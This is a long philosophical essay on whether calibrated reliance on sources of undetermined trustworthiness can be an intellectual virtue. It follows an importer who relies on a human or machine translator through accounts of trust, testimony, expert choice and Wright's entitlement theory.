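# Calibrated reliance on sources of undetermined trustworthiness: can it be an intellectual virtue?

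## What is calibrated reliance on a source of undetermined trustworthiness?

Calibrated reliance means relying on a source as much as the evidence about it supports, given what is at stake. People can practise it when they depend on a doctor, a thermometer, a newspaper or a piece of software and cannot tell whether the source is fit for their purpose. The subject belongs mainly to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and overlaps with the philosophy of trust and with experiments on how people use automated tools. The central question is whether a settled habit of calibrated reliance on such sources can be an intellectual virtue, a stable excellence of a person as a thinker and inquirer.

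An importer buys ceramic tiles from a manufacturer abroad, whose contracts are in a language she cannot read. She sends each contract to a translator and decides whether to sign based on the English version. She also drafts amendments in English, which the translator puts into the manufacturer's language. The translator may be a freelance linguist or a program on her laptop. If the English version wrongly assigns losses from breakage at sea to the manufacturer, she will probably find out when a shipment breaks.

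### Source, reliance and trust

A source is a person, an instrument, an institution, an AI system or anything else from which one takes information or work. To rely on a source is to act or reason in a way that succeeds only if the source performs as needed, and the importer does this each time she signs. One relies on a source for something in particular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom one would trust to water a plant but not to look after one's daughter. Similarly, the importer relies on the translator to tell her what the clauses mean, not whether the price is fair.

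Relying on something does not require certainty. Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, held that to rely on something happening, a person need only plan on the supposition that it will. This is close to acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The importer can accept that the manufacturer bears the loss from breakage when she works out her prices, even if she doubts it, but refuse to accept it when she decides whether to buy insurance.

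Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus a further attitude to the source, but they disagree about what that attitude is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier took trust to be reliance on another's good will. She distinguished it from mere reliance by arguing that when trust fails, the person who trusted is betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without letting them down.

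Katherine Hawley, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves a commitment. Suppose someone always brings leftovers to work and a colleague eats them. The colleague relies on that person, but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers unless the two had an understanding about lunch. *The Metaphysics of Trust* argues that people trust when they knowingly make themselves reliant on someone's doing their part in a shared enterprise. A freelance translator could be trusted on any of these accounts, but whether a machine could be is a separate dispute.

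*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* questions whether trust is a kind of reliance, treating reliance as action and trust as belief held from a "participant stance" (roughly, the stance one takes when dealing with a person rather than managing an object). The argument starts from the observation that a reason to rely may not be a reason to trust. If the manufacturer offers a large discount for signing today, the importer has a reason to rely on the translation she has, but the discount gives her no reason to trust the translator. Even if that conclusion about trust is wrong, the observation helps explain why reliance is the better candidate for calibration to the stakes. Stakes are practical reasons, and they bear on what she should do with a translation even when her opinion of the translator hasn't changed.

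Reliability is the rate at which a source performs correctly in a stated range of conditions. A translator might get 99 clauses in 100 right in ordinary sales contracts and far fewer in marine insurance policies, so an importer can learn little from a rate without knowing which conditions it covers. A source is trustworthy in a given matter if it is fit to be relied on in that matter. This requires competence and, where the source has aims of its own, a suitable disposition.

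A source can be reliable without being trustworthy. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and is known to have spies. She relies on this threat advantage and would have little to rely on without it. A translator who works faithfully because a bilingual lawyer rereads every tenth contract may likewise have a perfect record, but the record covers only conditions in which he expected someone to look. Baier also held that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability, because a person who trusts hands over some discretion. Translators have a lot of discretion. When a legal term has no English equivalent, for example, the translator must choose how to render it, and the importer depends on that choice.

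### Three ways in which trustworthiness can be undetermined

A source's trustworthiness is undetermined when the evidence available to the person relying on it does not settle whether it is trustworthy in the matter at hand. The importer may have some evidence, such as a reference, a professional certificate and two years of shipments without a dispute, and still not know whether this translator can handle this contract.

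Sometimes she has simply not checked yet. She could telephone the former clients the freelancer lists, or submit a sentence whose translation she already knows. It is sensible to do so before much depends on the answer, though the result may not carry over to the task she cares about. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), a study of how users of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu reacted to its built-in translation feature, describes people trying it on artificial codes and strings of symbols. They typically knew what the output should be, so they could verify it, and they took successes as evidence of an advanced system. When they used it on everyday languages they barely understood, they often could not judge the output.

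In other cases a check exists but costs more than it is worth. Paying a bilingual lawyer €600 to reread a contract would wipe out the profit on a €2,000 order. Cheaper checks tend to be incomplete. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed 73 English speakers with little Spanish a series of public health messages machine-translated into Spanish, and asked whether each was safe to pass to a neighbour or needed bilingual review first. Half were safe, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants who saw a back-translation (the Spanish machine-translated back into English) decided correctly in about 72 per cent of cases. This is useful, but participants were markedly better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones, and an importer runs the check to catch the bad ones.

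The hard case is a source whose trustworthiness the relier cannot check. Back-translation helps the importer check the amendments she drafts in English, because she can read the result. It doesn't help with the contracts she receives, because translating the English version back into the manufacturer's language produces another text she cannot read. Ki and colleagues note the same limit for people who read only the language of the translation. She could hire a second translator, but then she would have to judge how good the second one is, and two translation programs that agree may share a mistake. There are also facts about the first translator that she cannot check when she needs them. If the manufacturer offers him money to soften a clause, she cannot tell what he will do from his record on contracts where nobody offered him money.

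Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, observed people in something like this position. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they read a Spanish message with an English translation and chose which of two pictures matched it. The translations in the second and third rounds contained an error. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not detect any of the kinds of error, even clumsy English that could be spotted without Spanish. When the error pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose less accurately, but those with good Spanish did not. Errors did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choices.

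Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish over-relied on the translations because they could not assess them, not because they were confident in them. Only 63 of the visitors reported knowing no Spanish. The stakes were also low, and an importer with money at risk might try harder, but the study gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Visitors who had lost points to a misleading translation were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but doing so did not restore accuracy for those without good Spanish.

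This is why uncheckable trustworthiness is harder to deal with than trustworthiness that is merely unchecked or expensive to check. An importer who has not telephoned the references can telephone them, and one who balks at the lawyer's fee can pay it when an order is large enough. But if she has no way to test the translator, a larger order does not give her one. She still has to decide whether to rely on the translator, because if she refuses, she buys no tiles. The difficulty depends on her position, though. A colleague who grew up speaking the language might settle the meaning of the clause in ten minutes, if she has such a colleague and knows that she can rely on *him*.

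### What calibration adds

Reliance comes in degrees. The importer can use a translation to decide whether to consider an offer further, set provisional prices, sign a small trial order, or commit half her working capital. She can also insist on a clause that makes the English text the binding version, which reduces her loss if the translator has made a mistake. Overreliance is relying on a source when one should not, and underreliance is failing to rely on it when one should.

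How far she should rely on the translator depends on both the evidence and the stakes. Suppose her evidence suggests that one translated contract in fifty contains an error serious enough to cost her the whole order. On a €2,000 order the expected loss is €40, so the lawyer's €600 fee would be wasted. On a €500,000 order the expected loss is €10,000, so the fee is worth paying. What she knows about the translator is the same in both cases. In the uncheckable case, she also lacks a well-founded estimate of the error rate. How anyone can calibrate without one, or measure whether they have, is a separate problem.

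Researchers who study the use of AI systems often mean something different by "calibrated". *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) describes trust as calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, and both can change over time. Ki and colleagues similarly describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. These definitions suit an experimenter who knows the right answers, but they compare a person's conduct with facts that the person may be unable to learn. Suppose an importer rejects a translation because the translator's references turned out to be false. If the translation happened to be accurate, she would count as underreliant, although she did what her evidence supported.

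*The Value of Trust* argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that one trusts the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. When evidence is plentiful, people who follow it will mostly trust the right sources. When trustworthiness is undetermined, they can follow the evidence and still trust the wrong one, as when an importer relies on excellent references and hires a translator who has taken a bribe. Calibration to the evidence, rather than to actual trustworthiness, is what matters for virtue, because people are responsible for how they handle their evidence but hardly for failing to detect a bribe that nobody in their position could have detected.

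The question also concerns a stable disposition, not just one good decision. Imagine a second importer who signs whatever the same translator sends him and never asks about references. For a year every translation is correct, and his results are slightly better than the first importer's because he has paid no lawyer. His good year was luck, since he would have signed even if a reference had fallen through or an order had been fifty times larger. The first importer would have relied on the translator less in either case, so only her conduct shows a pattern that responds to evidence and stakes.

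*Justifying our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* similarly holds that a degree of confidence in a system's trustworthiness is justified only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to yield a high proportion of judgements matching the system's actual trustworthiness. A single lucky match is not enough. This is a good standard when somebody can establish the actual level of trustworthiness and count the matches, but the importer cannot do this.

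### Intellectual virtue, and the difficulty about success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes intellectual virtues as characteristics that promote intellectual flourishing or make someone an excellent cognizer, a description it takes to be uncontroversial. Philosophers disagree about which characteristics these are. On the reliabilist conception, intellectual virtues are dispositions that reliably produce true belief or knowledge, and a good memory is a standard example. If the importer accurately recalls what the manufacturer agreed to by telephone in March, her memory is working well whether or not she takes any pride in it. On the responsibilist conception, intellectual virtues are character traits that include good epistemic motives, such as caring about getting things right. For example, the importer is open-minded if she gives a fair hearing to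 a rival's complaint about a translator she likes. Some philosophers see no need to choose between the conceptions, since a person can be excellent in both ways.

Either conception raises a problem for calibrated reliance. Ernest Sosa, a leading reliabilist, defines a competence as a disposition that in appropriately normal conditions would ensure success or make it highly likely. The idea is often introduced with the example of an archer, who can see where her arrow lands, but the importer often cannot see whether her trust in her translator is well placed. A mistranslated clause does no harm until a dispute depends on it, and many contracts end without a dispute, so she would expect a year without trouble from a good translator and quite possibly from a mediocre one.

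Sosa's definition requires that success be likely, not that anyone confirm it, so the importer might have the competence without knowing. But neither she nor anyone advising her could then distinguish it from a run of luck, and she could not improve as archers do, by correcting for misses. Responsibilists can look to her motives, which are easier to examine. But Heather Battaly, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks whether virtues must also be reliable, as one of her main questions for any account of them. If they must, responsibilists face the same difficulty as reliabilists. Otherwise, an importer who cares about the truth but picks bad translators all her life could have the virtue of relying well. An intellectual virtue seems to require success, which a person cannot confirm when she has no way to check her source.

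## When may one believe a source one has not checked?

The importer cannot confirm that her translator has translated the contract correctly, and almost everyone who believes a doctor or a reference book is in a similar position. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

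### Relying on other people's evidence

Suppose an oncologist has good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and her patient has none. The patient may still have good reasons to believe that she has good reasons, because he knows she has done the kind of inquiry the question requires. Hardwig argues that the patient is then rational to believe her, even if he could never conduct the inquiry and would not understand her evidence if he saw it. Denying this would oddly imply that people become less rational as their society's knowledge grows, because each of them can verify a smaller share of it.

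Hardwig also claims that the patient's reasons are not evidence about smoking. They show only that the oncologist knows the subject, and the case against cigarettes does not get stronger when another patient learns that she studied it. One objection is that her opinion makes the claim more probable for the patient, which is what evidence normally does. Hardwig anticipates this and replies that most of his conclusions follow as long as the patient's reasons depend on the oncologist's. The objection still looks right, and calibrated reliance depends on it. If facts about a translator were not evidence of what a clause means, the importer would have no reason to doubt the translated clause when the translator's references turned out to be false.

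Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper on charmed particles that had 99 authors. The physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, then split into five groups to analyse it. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he added that such knowledge depends on the character of one's colleagues, who must be honest, competent, careful and realistic about the limits of what they know.

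Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually defer to the expert. He can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are good. The exception is when he has reason to doubt the expert's honesty. If the importer disputes her translator's choice of verb using a pocket dictionary, she should expect to be wrong. But if she learns that the manufacturer has been paying him, she can refuse to rely on him without finding any mistake in the translation. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test his arguments and will discover any dishonesty.

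All this assumes that the layperson has good reasons to think the expert knows. Hardwig grants that someone with no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them. The importer usually knows a little about who the experts are, but it is not obvious how much she needs to know to defer rationally.

### Does a hearer need evidence about the speaker?

Philosophers call anything people learn from the word of others "testimony". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a "Vulnerability problem" in which the hearer seems to have only the speaker's word to go on, which looks like a weak basis for belief.

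Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. The view goes back to David Hume, who wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we believe witnesses because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), asked whose observations Hume meant. If he meant humanity's, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about nearly all of them through testimony. If he meant one person's, they are far too few to justify the trust we place in testimony. The importer has compared some weather forecasts with the weather and some timetables with the trains, but she can infer almost nothing from this about the reliability of translations of marine insurance clauses.

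Elizabeth Fricker defended a more modest requirement in *Against Gullibility* (1994). A hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, but she need not show that testimony in general is reliable. She gets those grounds by monitoring the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, mostly without conscious effort. This avoids Coady's dilemma about testimony as a whole, but she may still have too little evidence about a particular speaker. The importer might notice her translator hesitate over a clause on the telephone, but she has less to monitor in a page of fluent English. The museum visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the errors that showed in the English.

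Close monitoring may be incompatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car, and so no longer seems to trust them. This is not an objection to monitoring a source that one merely relies on.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reasons against it. In 1764, Thomas Reid observed that children believe what they hear long before they could have evidence that adults are truthful, and that experience then teaches them caution. Coady added that if reports bore no relation to the facts, nobody could learn what words mean, so there would be no testimony for Hume to test. This is a good argument that some reports must be true, but it does not show how many, or on which subjects.

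*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) illustrates the dispute with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane. Reid would let one believe her, while Hume would first want some reason to think her credible. Reid seems right here, but nothing depends on where she grew up. Fricker objects that Reid's rule licenses gullibility. A hearer may have no reason for doubt only because he has not looked for one, or because a competent liar has avoided giving him one.

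Non-reductionists can reply that the right to believe lapses when the hearer ignores warning signs. The two sides then disagree mainly about the case in which an alert hearer finds no evidence for or against trusting the speaker. Even if the importer has a right to believe the translator in that case, that right does not determine how much money to risk on his being correct.

### Burge's argument for a default right

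Reid treated the readiness to believe others as part of human nature. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, tried in *Content Preservation* (1993) to show that reason itself supports it. His Acceptance Principle gives a person the right to accept any intelligible statement presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this right an entitlement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains as a warrant for belief that does not consist in having reasons. A child who sees a cup is entitled to believe that it is there, though she knows nothing about the reliability of eyesight. (Crispin Wright uses the same word for a right to certain background assumptions.)

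Graham sets out Burge's argument in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making one requires beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings have capacities such as perception and memory that mostly yield true beliefs in normal conditions. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, and the hearer may accept it if nothing counts against it.

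Liars pose a difficulty for Burge's view, because a translator who has taken a bribe can write intelligible English and may be acting rationally. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever one's personal interests. A liar's practical interests conflict with this function, and a hearer may presume that there is no such conflict unless he has special grounds for suspicion.

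Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, a rabbit's alarm response can have the function of detecting danger even if most alarms are false. Much of what people report also depends on perception, and Burge later held that perception need not be reliable even in normal conditions. Graham's last doubt, the most damaging for the importer, is that reason may have the function of leading the reasoner to the truth but not of passing it on to others. Making a statement is an action, so people weigh practical reasons in deciding what to say. The bribed translator believes the truth about the clause, and his reasoning may be sound when he decides to write something else.

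If Graham is right, people's general honesty may depend on contingent facts about social life, such as a freelancer's need for repeat business. One cannot assume that it extends to sources outside that social life.

### Computers and generated text

Burge extended his view to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which would take too long for any human to repeat by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem now rested partly on the empirical premise that carefully written programs give true results.

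Burge compared the computer with memory. A mathematician working through a long proof may rely on remembering that she has proved a lemma, without first testing her memory. Burge held that people may rely on such resources for reasoning unless they have grounds for doubt, and that a computer carrying out steps of a proof can be such a resource. He originally thought that beliefs gained from others' words could be justified independently of experience. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) recounts that he had given up this view by 2011 but still held that the reliability of what people say has a basis in reason.

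Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about the four-colour program but argue that the same reasoning does not cover neural networks and large language models. Appel and Haken knew what procedure their program followed and could have said what it was checking at any moment, which nobody can do for a trained network. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to recognise four-colourable graphs, makes no mistakes on test cases, and then classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. This result would be strong evidence for the theorem, but it would rest on the network's track record, as with a laboratory instrument. They propose having the opaque system write out a proof and a transparent program check it.

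The importer has no equivalent of the proof-checker. She might read how bilingual reviewers scored the translation program in tests, but then she is relying on their testimony.

Suppose her program is a language model, which engineers first trained to predict how texts continue and then adjusted towards answers that people or automatic tests had scored well. Burge's first step is doubtful here. An intelligible sentence is usually a sign that somebody meant it, but the model's fluency can be explained by its training on a vast quantity of text by people who meant what *they* wrote. The output depends on rational beings, but quite possibly none of them has ever considered who pays for the importer's broken tiles.

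A defender of Burge could say that the model need not be a rational being, since memory is not one either. But people can rely on memory in a proof because it preserves what went into it. Graham describes memory and testimony as conditionally reliable, meaning that their outputs are mostly true if their inputs are. A good translation preserves content in this sense. A plausible one usually does too, but not always. If sellers nearly always bear the loss from breakage and this contract makes the buyer bear it, the more plausible English sentence is the wrong one. Later training for accuracy may have removed the model's tendency to write that sentence, but one has to test whether it has done so for contracts in this language, because reflecting on intelligibility cannot settle the question.

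The step from rationality to truth is no stronger. Even if the model is rational in some sense, what its training rewarded depends on who scored its outputs. If the raters could not read the original, they would have rewarded translations that looked right to people in the importer's position.

On Burge's theory, it also matters whether the importer knows that a machine translated the text. As Graham explains it, an entitlement requires reliability only in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired the relevant ability. A person keeps the entitlement outside those conditions as long as she has no reason to think she has left them. Today's adults learned to understand language from other people. So an importer who believes a human translated the text into English is still entitled to accept it, while one who knows that a program did arguably has a reason to think conditions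 are no longer normal. She may still rely on the program, but she needs evidence about it.

### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Dormandy (2020) observes in *Introduction* that epistemologists often treat trust in oneself as a precondition of rationality. The importer cannot prove that her memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them before she has proof. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), and Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argue that trusting herself commits her to trusting other people to some extent.

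Foley points out that the importer acquired many of her opinions from others, so if theirs were generally unreliable, hers would be too. Other people's faculties and surroundings are also broadly like her own, so it would be inconsistent for her to trust herself and give their opinions no weight. This presumption in favor of others' opinions is weak, and Foley allows that it normally gives way when she already holds a conflicting opinion. Zagzebski starts from conscientiousness, which she defines as using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth. If the importer trusts herself because she is conscientious, she should also trust others whom she sees being conscientious. And if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to be right by believing the translator than by working the clause out for herself, she should let his view replace her own reasoning rather than weigh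 it alongside her own reasons.

The importer's need for her own faculties explains why she trusts them but does not make that trust reasonable, so it does not help to object that she can do without the translator's. If her self-trust is reasonable, it is presumably because faculties like hers tend to get things right, and that is also a reason to trust the translator's similar faculties. The argument therefore counts against giving other people's word no weight at all. It gives much less support to the belief that other people are honest. The importer's memory may fail her, but it cannot be bribed, as a translator can, and she knows from her own case that people with good faculties can lie.

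The argument gives little support to trust in non-human sources. A language model does not share the importer's faculties or upbringing, and she cannot presume that it is making a conscientious effort. The model learned from human writing, so she has some reason to think its output reflects what people believe, but it can also combine their words into claims that none of them made. Foley's point about influence applies more directly. If many of her beliefs already come from translation software, her confidence in those beliefs commits her to some confidence in the software. But she could equally well become less sure of the beliefs instead.

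Non-human sources may still deserve as much reliance as human ones, but the argument from self-trust doesn't support relying on them. People rightly rely on a thermometer, which has no faculties like ours, because somebody has tested it.

### Choosing between experts

The importer now has two English versions of the breakage clause. The freelancer's version says that the manufacturer bears the loss, and the program's version says that she does. Hardwig thought that a layperson faced with divided experts must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis, unless the experts can be ranked. Alvin Goldman was more hopeful, and in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use.

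She can begin with the arguments on each side. She cannot assess a point of foreign grammar, but she can ask the freelancer about the program's reading and see whether he has an answer. Goldman recognised that a quick and confident answer may show only skill in debate. The problem is worse with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent defence of either reading on request. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

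She can also look for agreement among further experts. Suppose she runs the contract through a second program, which also makes her bear the loss. Goldman's point is that this adds support only if the second source would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. In terms of odds:

odds after both = odds after the first × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that it agrees if the first is wrong)

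Leaving the freelancer aside, suppose the importer starts with even odds and each program is right about such clauses nine times in ten. The first result raises the odds to 9 to 1. If the programs err independently, a matching result from the second raises them to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If the second program always copies the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1. The programs may also share only some errors, perhaps because both learned from similar texts. If the second agrees with the first 96 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the odds rise only to 14.4 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The importer does not know the real figures, but she can see that agreement between two programs with similar training is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

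Goldman's third kind of evidence is the judgement of people qualified to assess the experts, which includes professional certificates. For the program, the nearest equivalent is a published test that covered contracts in the right language. Hardwig observed that consulting one expert about another refines one's dependence on experts but does not end it.

Evidence about interests and biases is easier for her to use, because she can often get it without knowing the language. She can ask who recommended the freelancer and whether he also works for the manufacturer. The program earns no commission on this order, but the company that sells it has an interest in advertising it as accurate.

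The last kind of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice can compile one even though she cannot tell whether the expert's statements are true when he makes them, because some become checkable later. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot verify the prediction of an eclipse when she hears it, but she can look up on the day. Similarly, if the freelancer wrote that claims for breakage must arrive within ten days, and the manufacturer rejects one on the eleventh day as late, the importer learns that the freelancer got that clause right.

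She can keep a list of such occasions, but it will be short because it will contain only clauses that mattered in a dispute. To conclude anything about the clause in front of her, she has to assume that he treated it as he treated those.

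## Can one reasonably rely on an assumption that nothing independent supports?

To use the freelancer's record at all, the importer also has to assume that her notes are accurate and that her eyes work. She could check either assumption, but she would have to make other assumptions to do so.

### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed such assumptions at length in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life, published in 1969. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for certain that he had hands, among other things. Wittgenstein thought that people leave such certainties alone while they inquire into something else, without having established them. "If I want the door to turn," he wrote, "the hinges must stay put." Historians, for example, check stories about Napoleon without checking whether every report of him is based on forgery.

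Hinges need not be especially well supported. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, points to another of Wittgenstein's images, the axis around which a body rotates. Nothing holds the axis in place, and it stays still only because everything else moves around it.

"This translator is accurate" is not a hinge on this scale. If the importer gave it up, she would have to reconsider some contracts, but she could go on reading English and buying tiles. It does play a similar part in one small inquiry, because she cannot learn what a contract says from the translation while leaving open whether the translator is accurate. But an astrologer's clients rely in the same way on the assumption that horoscopes are accurate, so an assumption can play this part without being reasonable.

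### Wright's conditions for entitlement

The British philosopher Crispin Wright tried to say when such assumptions are reasonable, mainly in "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?", his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He starts from a regress. A man who has his eyesight tested must read the optician's report, and in doing so he assumes that his eyes are working. Every check has presuppositions like this one, so anyone who had to check them all first would never finish an inquiry. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry cannot require checking every presupposition first.

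He defines a presupposition of an inquiry as a claim that one could not doubt beforehand without also doubting that the inquiry was competent or its result significant. An entitlement is a right to trust such a claim without evidence. (Burge's default right attaches to sources such as memory and testimony, while Wright's attaches to particular claims on which a method depends.) A person has one when the following conditions hold:

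- No counterevidence: there is no sufficient reason to believe that the claim is untrue.
- Regress: any attempt to justify the claim would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.
- Nothing to lose: the inquiry's failure would be no worse than not carrying it out, and its success would be better.

In reading the translation to find out what the contract says, the importer presupposes that the translator is accurate, and may well have no evidence against this. The regress condition is harder to meet. Wright considers someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket by rolling dice for each horse. This person has no entitlement to assume that the dice are a good guide, because anyone can find out who won by more basic and more secure means and compare the results with the predictions. The same is true of translations, since people fluent in both languages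 can read the clause and see whether the English matches.

The importer might reply that she knows no such people, or that she knows as little about the bilingual lawyer as about the translator. Wright does not specify whose checks count, which leaves some room for this reply. But if only the checks available to her counted, she could gain an entitlement by losing her bilingual colleague's telephone number, and that cannot give anyone a right to believe something. It makes more sense to count any more secure check that exists, whether or not she can use it. Wright's entitlement then covers hardly any ordinary sources, since somebody can check nearly every doctor, thermometer and translator. It does cover her assumption that her eyes and memory are working while she reads the English version.

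A source that nobody could ever check would be a harder case. Wright imagines a faculty of intuition that supposedly informs people about other possible worlds, cut off from ours in space and time. Nobody could compare its results with the facts, so trust in it seems to meet the regress condition. He answers that people might be entitled to assume that such a faculty works properly, but not to any particular view of what it detects. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright, 2014), he still considers distinguishing entitlements from prejudices perhaps the greatest challenge facing his theory. Translation avoids this difficulty, even for a language with one remaining speaker, because the importer could compare some of the clauses with what the manufacturer does.

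She also has something to lose. Wright's example of someone with nothing to lose is Robinson Crusoe, who is starving on an island where the only food is unfamiliar fruit. If the fruit is edible, he will live only if he eats it, and if it isn't, he will die whatever he does, so eating is at least as good as not eating. The importer may lose a €500,000 order if she relies on a bad translation, but only the profit she might have made if she refuses to rely on it. Her position is like Crusoe's only if she will go bankrupt without this shipment. Even Crusoe has a reason to eat the fruit but no reason to think it is edible.

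### Is the entitlement practical or epistemic?

Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, argues that a similar gap affects Wright's theory as a whole. It can be practically rational to adopt an attitude because somebody will reward one with chocolate for it, but that doesn't make the attitude epistemically rational, which is what the sceptic challenges. Wright also defends trust by appeal to its benefits. If a person trusts her senses and they are sound, she will learn a great deal, and if they aren't, she would have learned little anyway. Jenkins grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the trust epistemically rational.

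Jenkins imagines a goddess who promises that if someone believes one false claim, for which he has no evidence, the rest of his intellectual life will go brilliantly. The belief would bring him far more knowledge, but Jenkins argues that it would still be irrational, because each belief aims at getting its own subject right. She compares it to a crossword. Writing down a word that one has no reason to think correct is not good solving, even if the goddess will then supply all the other answers.

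Wright replies that a reason can depend on a person's goals and still be epistemic, if the goals are truth and understanding. He concedes that this isn't enough. In his own version of the case, a demon offers powerful new methods of mathematics to anyone who will believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without a proof. Accepting the offer might be worthwhile, but something would be wrong with the belief. So he adds that a real entitlement must not compromise any legitimate intellectual standard. Trusting one's senses seems to violate the standard that one should accept nothing without evidence, but Wright argues that this standard is incoherent, because nothing counts as evidence for anything else until some assumptions are in place.

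Jenkins had resisted an earlier form of this argument. She says it is not strange to hold that epistemic rationality can require something a person cannot do. If she is right, the fact that everyone must trust something without evidence does not show that doing so is rational. Wright's position seems stronger where the senses are concerned, since a standard that people could meet only by ceasing to inquire is little use to inquirers. But his reply doesn't help the importer, who can follow the coherent rule "Do not believe a translator without evidence" while inquiring into everything else. Her case is closer to that of Jenkins's scientist, who trusts readings from complex, sensitive instruments for several years without ever checking them. The scientist had to stop checking somewhere, but it was not fully responsible to leave those instruments unchecked.

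### Does the risk spread?

Even if the importer is entitled to assume that her translator is accurate, it is not clear that she can know what the contract says. Wright raised this problem for his own view and called it leaching. If people merely take an assumption for granted, its weakness may seep up into every belief that rests on it. The importer runs a risk in assuming that the translator is accurate, so she apparently also runs one in believing that the manufacturer bears the loss from breakage, and knowledge is supposed to be safe from that sort of risk.

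Wright answers that the risk attaches to the importer's belief that her evidence is reliable, rather than to her belief about the clause. If the translator is accurate, the importer has reliable evidence about the clause and her belief about it can be knowledge, so she may know what the clause says without knowing that she knows it.

Other philosophers find this answer inadequate. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection remains unresolved. Wright and his critics had traced it to the principle that justification for a belief extends to what follows from that belief. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* holds that the objection depends instead on the principle that, roughly, a conclusion cannot have a standing that its basis lacks, and that Wright's solution therefore fails. *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* (2021) uses probabilities to argue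 that, in important cases, accepting an assumption without support cannot secure evidence-based justification for the beliefs that rest on it. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (Moretti and Wright, 2022) also restates the objection in terms of probability and offers two responses.

Whatever the outcome for the senses, the risk clearly spreads in the importer's case. Suppose that a careful translator gets 99 in 100 clauses of this kind right and a careless one 70 in 100, and that she thinks it 60 per cent likely that hers is careful. The chance that the breakage clause is right is then

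0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.874

or about 87 per cent. If she simply assumes that he is careful, she will put it at 99 per cent. Her estimate of the chance of an error will fall from 12.6 per cent to 1 per cent, although she has learned nothing. The same mistake would affect her view of every other clause in the contract, because a careless translator is likely to have been careless throughout.

Wright also says that a claim to know is still worth making when the only remaining risk lies in conditions that everyone in the conversation trusts. Two people discussing the weather both assume there is a material world, so neither misleads the other by leaving this unsaid. The manufacturer does not share the importer's trust in the translator. He can read the original, and he may profit if she has misunderstood it.

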